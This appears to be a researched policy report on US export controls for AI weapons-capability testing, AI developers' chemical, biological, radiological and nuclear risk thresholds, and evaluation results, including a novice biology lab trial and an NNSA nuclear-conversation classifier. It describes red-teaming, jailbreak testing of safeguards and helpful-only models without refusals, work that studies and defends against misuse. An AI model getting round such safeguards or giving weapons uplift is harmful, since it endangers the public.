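# Should export control rules for AI safety testing cover chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as well as biological ones?

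## What is being tested, and how can an export rule apply to a test?

A CBRN capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Large developers run such tests on their most capable models, using their own staff, outside specialists and government institutes. The tests are meant to measure uplift, which is how much better a person would do at a dangerous task with the model than with search engines, libraries and other resources already available.

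United States law restricts the export of weapons, of civilian goods with military uses, and of the know-how behind both. Two sets of regulations matter most here. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. These rules can affect AI testing because a thorough test of a dangerous capability tends to leave a written record of dangerous information. Showing that record to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even within the United States.

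### What a test leaves behind

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how AI models are tested for biological risks. Biosecurity experts and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points) probe a model on each stage of the path to a biological weapon. They use short-answer questions to test what the model knows, and longer "agentic" tasks, in which it plans and carries out many steps, to test whether it can complete a piece of laboratory planning from start to finish. They also have the model work on a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one, or discuss weapon ideas at length, to judge whether it would make an attacker more skilful. They record how easily a user can get round the model's safeguards through clever prompting (jailbreaking).

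Testing produces files at every stage. Before anyone runs the model, the team writes a set of questions and, for most formats, a scoring guide that describes what a good answer would contain. The run produces the prompts and the model's answers. Graders then write notes, and a report describes what the model could do and where its safeguards failed. If the report leads to new safeguards, engineers may need to see the harmful answers to block them, which means sharing the material again. Bloomfield and colleagues note that this work can involve controlled transfers too.

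A laboratory can't give all its test material a single export classification, because some parts are sensitive and others may not be. The scoring guide contains the correct answers even when the model fails the test and its own answers are useless. A good prompt can also reveal sensitive information, since its author has to know which step of a process is hard in order to ask about it. A table of pass rates may contain nothing that an export rule could cover.

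Several organisations are usually involved in a test. Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting, Nemesys Insights and the British government's AI institute (now the UK AI Security Institute) among the outside evaluators that developers have used, and note that this small field includes many foreign nationals. Their examples are ordinary working arrangements: a Canadian at an AI laboratory who writes prompts, an American contractor who shares a test protocol with a British employee of the developer, and a European academic at an American university who reads the final report.

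### When showing something is exporting it

Under the EAR, an "item" can be a commodity, software or "technology", and technology is the category that matters for tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for other listed activities such as operation, installation, maintenance and repair. The information can take any form, from a blueprint to a conversation. The ITAR equivalent is "technical data". According to *Technical data* in the eCFR, the government's online Code of Federal Regulations, the term covers information required for the design, development, production, operation or modification of defence articles, as well as classified information about them. It excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

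Neither definition depends on who or what produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* therefore concludes that a model's answer can be controlled information, just as an engineer's memo can. The article also reports a small trial by the Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group. The institute worked with a specialist who used to do classification work for DDTC. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of the US Munitions List, the ITAR's list of military items. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

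That trial is only a proof of concept. Nobody built anything to check that the answers were right, and the institute keeps the categories secret, so readers can't tell whether any of them concerned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Khawam and Schnabel also run the Law Reform Institute, so the legal argument about biosecurity tests and the trial that supports it come largely from one small group. Still, the reading of the definitions is natural, and their wording doesn't exempt machine-written text.

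The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines "export" to include both sending an item out of the country and releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the regulations call a "deemed export". A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a member of certain protected groups such as refugees. The term also covers foreign companies, foreign governments and international organisations. A visual inspection that reveals the technology counts as a release, and so does an oral or written exchange. The statute behind the regulations, which CustomsMobile's *Definitions* reprints, also defines export to include release to a foreign person in the United States.

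The ITAR also have a deemed export rule, and it covers more countries. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a compliance page for its researchers, sets out the difference. Under the EAR, a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, and to any where they hold permanent residency. If a British evaluator was born a citizen of another country, Commerce would treat a release to them as an export to Britain only, while State would treat it as an export to both countries.

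Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption that meets a set standard protects it and nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries of concern. But knowingly giving a foreign colleague the password requires the same authorisation as giving them the contents.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, which is BIS's authorisation for a particular export or other regulated activity. For many combinations of item and country, there is no licence requirement. Where there is one, the exporter may be able to use a licence exception, a standing permission in the regulations to export without a licence if stated conditions are met. The ITAR are stricter. Nearly every export of technical data to a foreign person needs DDTC's authorisation, and there are few exemptions.

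### Why the exclusions for public information may not help

Both regimes exclude public information, and much of what a model writes restates public information. Under the EAR, unclassified technology counts as "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on its dissemination, for instance in an open library, at an open conference or on a public website. A manuscript sent to a journal's reviewers also qualifies if the author intends its contents to become public on acceptance.

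The ITAR's term, "public domain", is narrower than Commerce's "published". Berkeley Lab's staff guide, *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, reproduces the list of ways information can enter the public domain, including bookshops, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Public release in any other form qualifies only after the responsible government agency has approved it. A web page may therefore count as "published" under Commerce's rules without being in the "public domain" under State's.

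The EAR and the ITAR also exclude fundamental research. The EAR defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Its exclusion covers only technology that the researchers intend to publish. The ITAR exclusion applies to research at accredited American institutions of higher learning, so a company's laboratory can't rely on it for its own work.

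Confidential test results fit these exclusions badly. Developers keep the hazardous parts of their results secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly because publishing them would defeat the purpose of the test. Under a note in the EAR, however, once a company decides to keep research results restricted or proprietary, the technology in them becomes subject to the regulations. Berkeley Lab warns its researchers that signing a confidentiality agreement can have this effect, and an outside evaluator will usually have to sign one before seeing an unreleased model. Research that its authors voluntarily submit to US government review before publication still counts as intended for publication if they release it in line with that review. This could cover a paper with the hazardous details removed, but hardly the model's raw answers.

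A harder case is an answer in which every fact appears in some open source but no source puts the facts together. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such a combination may be new controlled information, and that the ability to produce it is what makes a model worth testing. Just Security takes the same view and adds that a reply to one person's prompt is not a publication, even when the model itself is open to everyone. This reading of the rules is plausible, but it is unclear how far it extends. A paraphrase of one textbook almost certainly still counts as published, and a paraphrase that combines three textbooks probably does too. At some point beyond that, the selection and ordering of the facts become the know-how, but neither article cites a court or agency ruling that identifies that point.

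Neither article discusses how the rules apply to wrong answers. Both definitions concern information that is "necessary" or "required" for making or using something, and a method that does not work is hard to describe as necessary for anything. But someone has to check whether the method works, and the person best able to do so may be a foreign expert to whom the laboratory is not yet sure it can show the answer.

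### An example: a Canadian colleague in San Francisco

Suppose a model in a biological test gives an answer that the laboratory's filter flags as hazardous. An American member of the team wants to ask the virologist at the next desk, a Canadian citizen on a work visa, for an opinion on it. The laboratory's export lawyer would analyze the situation roughly as follows.

1. **Status.** The virologist is a foreign person. If she had a green card the inquiry would stop here, because passing the information to her inside the United States would not be an export under either regime.
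2. **Content.** If the answer is general microbiology, neither regime applies. If it contains information necessary to produce a pathogen or toxin on the Commerce Department's list, it is EAR technology. If it concerns an agent that someone has designed or modified for military purposes, it may be ITAR technical data.
3. **Exclusions.** The team searches the open literature. If the same method is already there, the virologist can probably read the answer. If it is not, the answer is confidential company information and no exclusion applies.
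4. **Release.** Turning the screen towards her is enough, and so is reading the answer aloud. At that moment the laboratory has exported to Canada, and under the ITAR also to any other country whose citizenship she has held.
5. **Permission.** Canada belongs to the Australia Group, the states that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological items, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that certain biological technologies can go to member countries with no licence. Under the ITAR the laboratory needs DDTC's authorisation, since the special exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia leave out controlled information on biological agents.

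So one glance at a screen may require no permission, or an authorisation that can take a month or more, depending on what the answer contains. Bloomfield and colleagues use a similar scene, an American and a Canadian in a Manhattan office, to show how odd the deemed export rule looks. By their own account, though, the EAR part of that scene will often require no licence. A licence is more likely to be needed if the material is military or the colleague comes from outside the Australia Group. Even when no licence is needed, the laboratory has to check the answer's content and the exclusions before the virologist sees anything, and classifying such information takes hours of expert work, according to Just Security.

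Staffing the test only with Americans removes the deemed export, but a separate EAR rule restricts what US persons anywhere in the world may do to help make biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should fall outside that rule, and they want BIS to confirm this.

### The question in dispute

Two documents raised the problem with the US government in late 2025. In one, dated 27 October, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have BIS and DDTC either issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in AI safety work on all four CBRN domains "and other sensitive domains", or confirm that developers don't need them (Lehane, 2025). The aim was to let vetted personnel do essential testing without a lengthy licence process.

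In a 2 December article in the legal publication Lawfare, Bloomfield and colleagues asked the same two agencies for guidance on biosecurity tests and for a narrow EAR exception with a parallel ITAR exemption. They said the agencies should also address chemical, radiological and nuclear tests now, because developers usually run them alongside the biological ones and covering them together would avoid piecemeal fixes later.

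Existing law already controls some test material, and neither proposal asks for more controls, in biology or the other domains. The proposals differ on whether the government should write an exemption for testing, and the official guidance that goes with it, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests together or domain by domain.

Neither proposal argues at length for the wide scope. OpenAI's request is one bullet point in an eleven-page letter that is mostly about energy, manufacturing and jobs, and Bloomfield and colleagues give the other three domains a single paragraph at the end of a case about biology. Both proposals also address only BIS and DDTC. The EAR lists technology for producing special nuclear material as controlled by the Energy Department, and a Commerce licence exception does not normally apply to exports that another agency licenses. An exemption from BIS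 and DDTC could therefore leave out part of the nuclear domain, even if it were meant to cover nuclear risks.

Controls on chips and model weights are a separate subject. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions or alter it. Chip and weight controls are meant to keep rivals from gaining that capability. A foreign evaluator can do much of the work described above without the weights, because she needs only the prompts and the answers. The August 2026 text of the EAR still contains a rule on model weights produced abroad, though this doesn't prove that BIS enforces it, and the case for a testing exemption does not depend on that rule.

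Just Security focuses mainly on another problem, which is deciding who the exporter is when an anonymous user overseas draws controlled information out of a public chatbot. The developer often can't tell who is reading a public chatbot's answers, but in a test it knows its evaluators by name and can check their nationality, limit their access and log what they see. Just Security points out that universities and defence contractors already manage foreign staff this way, under written "technology control plans", and suggests that AI laboratories do the same. Such a plan keeps controlled material away from unauthorised people, but a foreign expert whose job is to read that material would still need authorisation.

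## Why are chemical, radiological and nuclear tests run alongside biological ones?

Bloomfield and colleagues claim that developers usually evaluate all four risks at the same time, but they give no examples, and the developers' own documents support only part of the claim. Most of the testing that developers publish is biological. They often include chemical tests too, under the same thresholds and sometimes on the same scoring sheet. They publish radiological and nuclear tests much less often. These share a heading with the other two mainly because governments, companies and now legislators use one name for all four.

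### An old category

The grouping is much older than AI. In 1948 the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments excluded from its remit atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. It called them all "weapons of mass destruction". The purpose was to divide work between UN bodies, and the commission didn't claim that these weapons had materials, methods or experts in common.

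"CBRN" is a later label for the same four, and AI developers adopted it as a single category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, had four tracked categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Each category had one scale from low to critical, so a model received a single grade for CBRN as a whole.

Anthropic did much the same in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic (2026), the March 2025 version added another CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop such weapons. The next version, from May 2025, still set weapons thresholds for all four domains together.

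A single scale for all four risks is easy to run and lets a company tighten safeguards as soon as any one of them rises. But a high CBRN grade may be due entirely to biological risk, and readers can't tell that from the grade alone.

### From four domains to two

Both companies have since taken radiological and nuclear weapons out of their main thresholds, starting with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities as one category. When OpenAI announced the framework, it put "Nuclear and Radiological" on a separate list of research categories, which could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. The company said it was still working on threat models (accounts of who might do harm, and how) and advanced tests for these areas.

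Anthropic followed in February 2026. Early that month, its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report a developer issues with a new model, still included a finding on CBRN risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, has no threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons. Its two weapons thresholds both cover chemical and biological weapons jointly.

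The company now calls these two levels CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, defines them as follows:

- **CB-1** is about known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
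- **CB-2** is about new weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier. With such a model, a well-resourced team could go all the way from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic revised the second definition in May to follow the threat more closely. The February version referred to weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, with some uncertainty, and treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July.

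A model can reach CB-1 through either kind of weapon, since the definition reads "chemical and/or biological". An outsider who learns that a model has reached CB-1 therefore doesn't know whether it would have done so on chemistry alone. The CBRN grade has the same ambiguity, but among four kinds of weapon instead of two.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to meet California and EU rules, keeps the four-domain heading. However, the upper two of its three tiers are worded more narrowly. The lowest tier describes a model that offers little beyond public sources, and could apply to any domain. The second refers to novices making known biological or chemical threats. The third covers an expert developing a highly dangerous new kind of threat, with a biological example, or a model completing the production of a biological threat without human help.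 A model that became unusually good at nuclear questions would have no obvious tier to move up to.

The same document explains that OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and puts biological tests first because it thinks biological threats could be the most severe. OpenAI says nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", so it leaves at least part of the nuclear assessment to people with security clearances. It promises further research on nuclear and radiological threats and says it will consult "national security stakeholders" on how to assess them.

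Other developers have set their thresholds differently. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a single level for CBRN uplift. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covered chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for radiological or nuclear ones. A joint CBRN level doesn't mean that developers report equally on each domain, however. Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts, but Bloomfield and colleagues' account of those disclosures mentions only biological expertise.

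### Laws that name all four

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 named the same four kinds of weapon.

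The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also treats CBRN as one risk. Signatories with the most capable models have to assess it along with cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework has the same four headings, as does a *Safety and Security Framework* from August 2025 on the website of METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

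These laws can't be the origin of the grouping, because OpenAI was already grading CBRN as a unit in 2023, but the laws do help keep it in place. Anthropic and OpenAI now set weapons thresholds for two domains when they choose their own priorities, but name four when they write for regulators. Anthropic says that its Frontier Compliance Framework, published to satisfy SB 53, describes how it assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its own policy has thresholds for only the first two, and Anthropic explains in a footnote that separate documents will deal with legal requirements that go further.

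A developer can name a domain in a compliance document without testing it as thoroughly as the others. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but it doesn't prescribe nuclear or radiological tests. Under its compliance framework, Anthropic applies the same levels, CB-1 and CB-2, to Mythos 5.1. OpenAI believes its framework meets the law's baseline, but states in it that nobody can fully study the nuclear part without access to classified information.

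OpenAI has described the state laws as an emerging consensus for Congress to adopt. In June 2026 it proposed a federal law under which developers would evaluate their models for CBRN risks, among others. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on that proposal, Khan (2026) doubts that the existing frameworks are ready for this, because the state laws, the EU code and the voluntary commitments don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, and there is no agreed method for evaluating CBRN capability. On weapons, the four CBRN categories may be the most settled thing these texts have in common. An export rule could use those categories to set its scope, but its drafters would still have to decide what counts as a proper test in each domain.

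### Do the four belong together?

There is a good case that biological and nuclear risks don't belong together, because the barriers to making the weapons differ so much. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives figures that show the difference. The American biological weapons programme of the Second World War had a budget of $60 million, close to 3 per cent of what the Manhattan Project spent on the atomic bomb. Saddam Hussein's Iraq later spent around $10 billion trying to build nuclear weapons and failed. In 2017, by contrast, two Canadian scientists doing medical research recreated an extinct relative of the smallpox virus for about $100,000.

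These sums aren't strictly comparable, since recreating a virus in a laboratory is not the same as building a weapon, but they suggest where a chatbot's advice would matter most. If a person mainly lacks knowledge, a model that supplies it removes most of the obstacle. Someone who wants a nuclear weapon also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't provide. OpenAI makes this argument for putting nuclear tests behind biological ones.

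The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and need no fissile material or secret bomb design. OpenAI deals with nuclear and radiological threats in one passage, and every reason it gives there concerns nuclear weapons. It seems to have left radiological risk out of its thresholds along with nuclear risk, without a separate argument. There may be a good one, for instance that a radiological weapon would usually kill fewer people than a successful biological attack, but it isn't in the document. Pairing domains can hide a gap in the reasoning as easily as grouping all four.

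Defenders of joint testing can reply that tests don't need to rely on the same science to run on the same schedule. A developer has to decide once whether to release a model, and virologists, chemists and nuclear engineers can each test it before then without agreeing on a method.

This seems right as a defence of the shared timetable. It gives less support for a common threshold, which would require someone to decide how much help with a chemical weapon is as serious as a given amount of help with a biological one. It also assumes that specialists in every field can run their tests in the same setting. If a proper nuclear test needs classified information, a company can schedule it but can't run it with its ordinary staff and computers. The government has the knowledge and the secure facilities, but Khan notes that using them to evaluate commercial models would take arrangements between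 agencies, security clearances and data-sharing agreements that don't yet exist in usable form.

### Same team, same week or same chapter?

Testing several domains together for one release saves time and work. Bloomfield and colleagues say that competition pushes laboratories to finish their evaluations within weeks, which leaves little time for four separate rounds of testing. Testers also need a "helpful-only" version of the model, which developers prepare without the training that makes it refuse. An ordinary version often refuses dangerous questions, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model knows. It makes sense to prepare and secure the helpful-only version once and then give every group of specialists access to it.

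The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes a test that covered both biology and chemistry. Anthropic asked specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to develop catastrophic scenarios in their own fields with the model's help. Participants generally worked with the same early helpful-only version and had the same web search and research tools. They then rated the results on the same scales, from 0 to 4 for uplift and from 0 to 3 for feasibility. The scales are general enough to suit either science. An uplift score of 2, for example, means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields.

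The sharing does not extend to the automated tests, which are all biological in Anthropic's weapons assessment. They cover virology, the screening of DNA orders and the design of biological sequences. In an outside review of the company's finding, MCNAIR notes that the newest automated test for CB-2 is an RNA design task that first appeared in a system card in May 2026. The Mythos 5.1 card does include an organic chemistry benchmark, but it is in the life sciences part of the general capabilities chapter and measures how useful the model is to researchers. In principle, developers could use the same test harness, the software that sets tasks for a model and records its answers, for every domain.

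Efficiency also doesn't explain why these four domains should be grouped together. The same system card covers cyber attacks and the risks of AI systems acting autonomously, and those tests concern the same model and the same release. If a common deadline were reason enough to group tests, cyber tests would belong with the biological ones. The deadline explains why a developer does all this work in the same period, but the heading "CBRN" on some of it comes from the old category.

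Separate teams seem to be normal for testing outside biology. OpenAI's report on o1, its 2024 model, has one of the fuller public descriptions of radiological and nuclear testing. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team found nine radiological and nuclear specialists, and the company screened them for relevant experience in industry and government. They learned the risk thresholds, which covered all four CBRN domains, and then questioned an unreleased version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. These specialists were at least a separate group, and the description doesn't indicate that they saw the biological material.

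"The same week" is harder to check, because system cards rarely date individual tests, but the Mythos 5.1 card suggests that testing took longer. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model during training. Many of the scores from red-teaming and from the automated CB-1 tests come from an early snapshot, while the automated CB-2 tests used the finished model, so even the biological tests didn't all use the same version. OpenAI says its risk assessments may take place throughout a model's life, including after release. "The same release cycle" would therefore be a fairer description than "the same time".

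In Anthropic's reports, the chapter heading has sometimes been broader than the contents. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a section on CBRN evaluations, but its threat models and tests concentrated on biology. In the shorter report on Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic listed only biological results under "CBRN evaluations". By September 2026 the heading had narrowed to chemical and biological risks, which is closer to what the chapter contains. The company's wider risk report of August 2026 seems to have the same scope on weapons, since Zvi's (2026) summary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, mentions biological and chemical weapons alongside autonomy and automated AI research.

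Anthropic tests biology and chemistry together, with specialists in both working on one model for one release and scoring it on one sheet. For radiological and nuclear risks, the public record shows a separate group of experts at OpenAI in 2024 and, since then, mostly a shared label. Developers may do more than they publish, particularly where the work is classified, so a thin public record doesn't prove that they do no nuclear testing. But it gives little support for the phrase "usually evaluated at the same time" when applied to those two domains.

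For export control, putting the results of these tests in one report may matter more than running the tests at the same time. Specialists can be limited to material from their own domain, but anyone who reads the full report sees all of it. Anthropic lists export control regulations among its reasons for cutting passages from its public risk reports. Outside reviewers get a fuller version, and the company says it will remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. If such a report covers several domains and the reviewer is a foreign person, the company has to check each part against the rules for that domain before sharing it.

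## How do the tests differ from one domain to another, and what have they found?

How closely a laboratory has to check its test material depends on how the test worked. Some biological tests are multiple-choice, while others have people work in a laboratory for two months. The longest-running nuclear tests of a commercial model took place in a top secret setting. The published figures also measure different things. Anthropic's best-known figure on nuclear weapons, for example, measures how well a filter works, not how much knowledge the model contains.

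### Biology: question sets and agentic tasks

The system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 describes three kinds of automated test for known biological weapons, the subject of the company's CB-1 threshold. The first is the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test that includes questions with images. The second consists of two longer agentic tasks about acquiring a virus, which Anthropic developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. The third measures whether a model can design DNA orders that would get past the screening systems of gene-synthesis companies.

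Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the virology test, where human experts had averaged 0.221. On the long tasks it scored 0.802 and 0.872, both above the 0.80 mark past which Anthropic considers a score notable. For seven of ten pathogens, its DNA designs succeeded against at least one screening method. Anthropic's lower threshold for concern is success with all ten pathogens, and its higher threshold is defeating every screening method for at least one. The company doubts that differences between models on this test would carry over to real DNA orders.

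These scores are meant to estimate the most the model could do. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model and a helpful-only version, then reported the best result for each test. Someone using the released model, with its safeguards, would usually get less help.

For new weapons (CB-2), Anthropic uses two design tasks from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, participants receive RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment, then predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno gave 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology two to three hours to do this task. Opus 5's average over eight attempts beat three-quarters of them at both prediction and design, but did not beat the best. In the other task, the model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will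 assemble properly. Opus 5, by reasoning alone, did this better than a specialised protein model.

Anthropic treats both tasks as early indicators. A model that failed them probably could not design a dangerous sequence, but a model that passed might not be able to either. Dyno keeps the sequences unpublished so that no model can have learned them in training. The export rules' exclusion for published information therefore doesn't cover them, but a foreign tester is unlikely to need a licence for material unrelated to any listed item. Some of the hardest biological tests may thus raise fewer export control issues than a simple question about a known pathogen.

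Anthropic did not run human trials or expert red-teaming on Opus 5 because it judged the model no more capable than the earlier Claude Mythos 5. It had run both on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, including trials of how much the model could help people acquire biological weapons. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 helped enough to require stronger safeguards, so it released the model with them.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

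A model that can answer questions about virology may not be able to help a beginner do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial that directly tested whether models give beginners practical help. They describe it as the largest public trial of its kind. Earlier human studies had mostly tested written plans and information searches, and the few done in a laboratory were small, short or both.

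The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers.

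Five tasks, carried out with a harmless virus, together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no method. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). We can infer almost nothing about which group had the advantage from a difference of one person.

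Other results favoured the models slightly. In the model group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The model group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight handicap to a considerable gain.

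Models that beat experts on written benchmarks helped beginners little. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because benchmark questions are written in an expert's vocabulary, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the genetic assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because people learn things from watching someone's hands that they don't learn from text. Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

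The trial is weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people finished. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial's other limits could bias its result in either direction. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the process into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so even the few participants who finished hadn't shown that they could do the whole job alone. But the participants were beginners at prompting too, and they used models from mid-2025. Opus 5 is a year newer, and a trial with current models could produce a different result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

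A trial like this can start with little export-sensitive material. Participants are given goals but no methods, and the published entry criteria include no citizenship or security clearance requirement. The chat logs are harder to plan for because nobody knows beforehand what a model without its usual filters will output when 77 people use it over eight weeks.

### Chemistry: a shared threshold with fewer tests

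Anthropic's thresholds are the same for chemistry and biology, but chemistry gets much less testing of its own. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming for Opus 5, so its measurements of the model's weapons capabilities did not cover chemistry. Chemical defence specialists did take part in red-teaming Mythos 5.1.

For Opus 5, Anthropic relied on usage controls instead. It monitors conversations for chemical risks and runs classifiers that block high-priority chemical weapons content with no legitimate civilian use. This may be reasonable for a model that isn't the company's most capable.

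A much-cited result on chemical weapons predates today's chatbots. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues reversed software that normally steers drug candidates away from toxicity. Within six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including a known nerve agent, though they made none of them. The software was a specialised molecule generator used by professional chemists, so the result doesn't show how much a general model would help a beginner, who would also have to obtain restricted ingredients and handle them safely.

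The US government also tests for chemical risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates developers' models before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are not on that list because another department has the expertise.

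### Nuclear tests in a classified setting

That department is the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and went on to its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They looked for ways people could misuse the models, for instance to develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

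The setting of a test matters because someone has to judge the model's answers. OpenAI's work with nine outside specialists in 2024 showed that a company can question a model about nuclear and radiological subjects itself. But a tester who works only from open sources can't recognise an answer that matches a secret. NNSA's staff can, but once they confirm a match, the record of the test may be too sensitive to show to the company's engineers.

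Anthropic didn't disclose what NNSA found, although it told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations. The public therefore can't tell whether the specialists found the models' answers useless or alarming. Anthropic and NNSA later built a monitoring tool, which suggests that they took the risk seriously, but they might have built it as a precaution whatever the tests found.

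### What does 96 per cent measure?

The tool is a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic explains how it and NNSA built the classifier without exchanging sensitive information. NNSA couldn't release classified information, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations.

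NNSA used its red-teaming to prepare a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish questions about weapons from questions about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team, which used it to build a classifier. To test the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated more of them, over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier's results matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier based on the agency's comments, then repeated the process.

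The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels matched those that people had already assigned to the invented prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described this as accuracy in determining when a conversation is likely to cause harm, but the test doesn't support that broad a claim. It didn't measure whether Claude could help anyone build a weapon, or whether someone trying to build one would phrase their questions in the same way as the prompts.

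Anthropic's figures also imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying, while in real traffic nuclear conversations of any kind are rare. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Having no false alarms among those is a good result, but it would not be surprising even if the true rate were 2 or 3 per cent. Across millions of ordinary conversations, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber the real warnings.

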